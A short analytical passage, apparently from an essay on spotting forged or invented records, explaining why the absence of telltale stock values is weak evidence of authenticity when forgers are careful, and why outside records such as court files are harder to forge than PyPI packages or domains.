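When authors are careless, a stock value can still be informative, as in the first row, but its absence is only weak evidence that a record is genuine. When a forger is careful, its absence is almost no evidence. If forgers remove the stock values from 90% of the records a list would catch, about 5% of the unflagged records are invented, practically the same share as before the search.

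Removing these signs is easier than planting them, because forgers control their own text but need some way to influence other people's records. Checking an outside record makes forgery harder only if the forger can't add to that record. Anyone can add a package to PyPI or buy a domain, but few people can add a judgment to a court's files.
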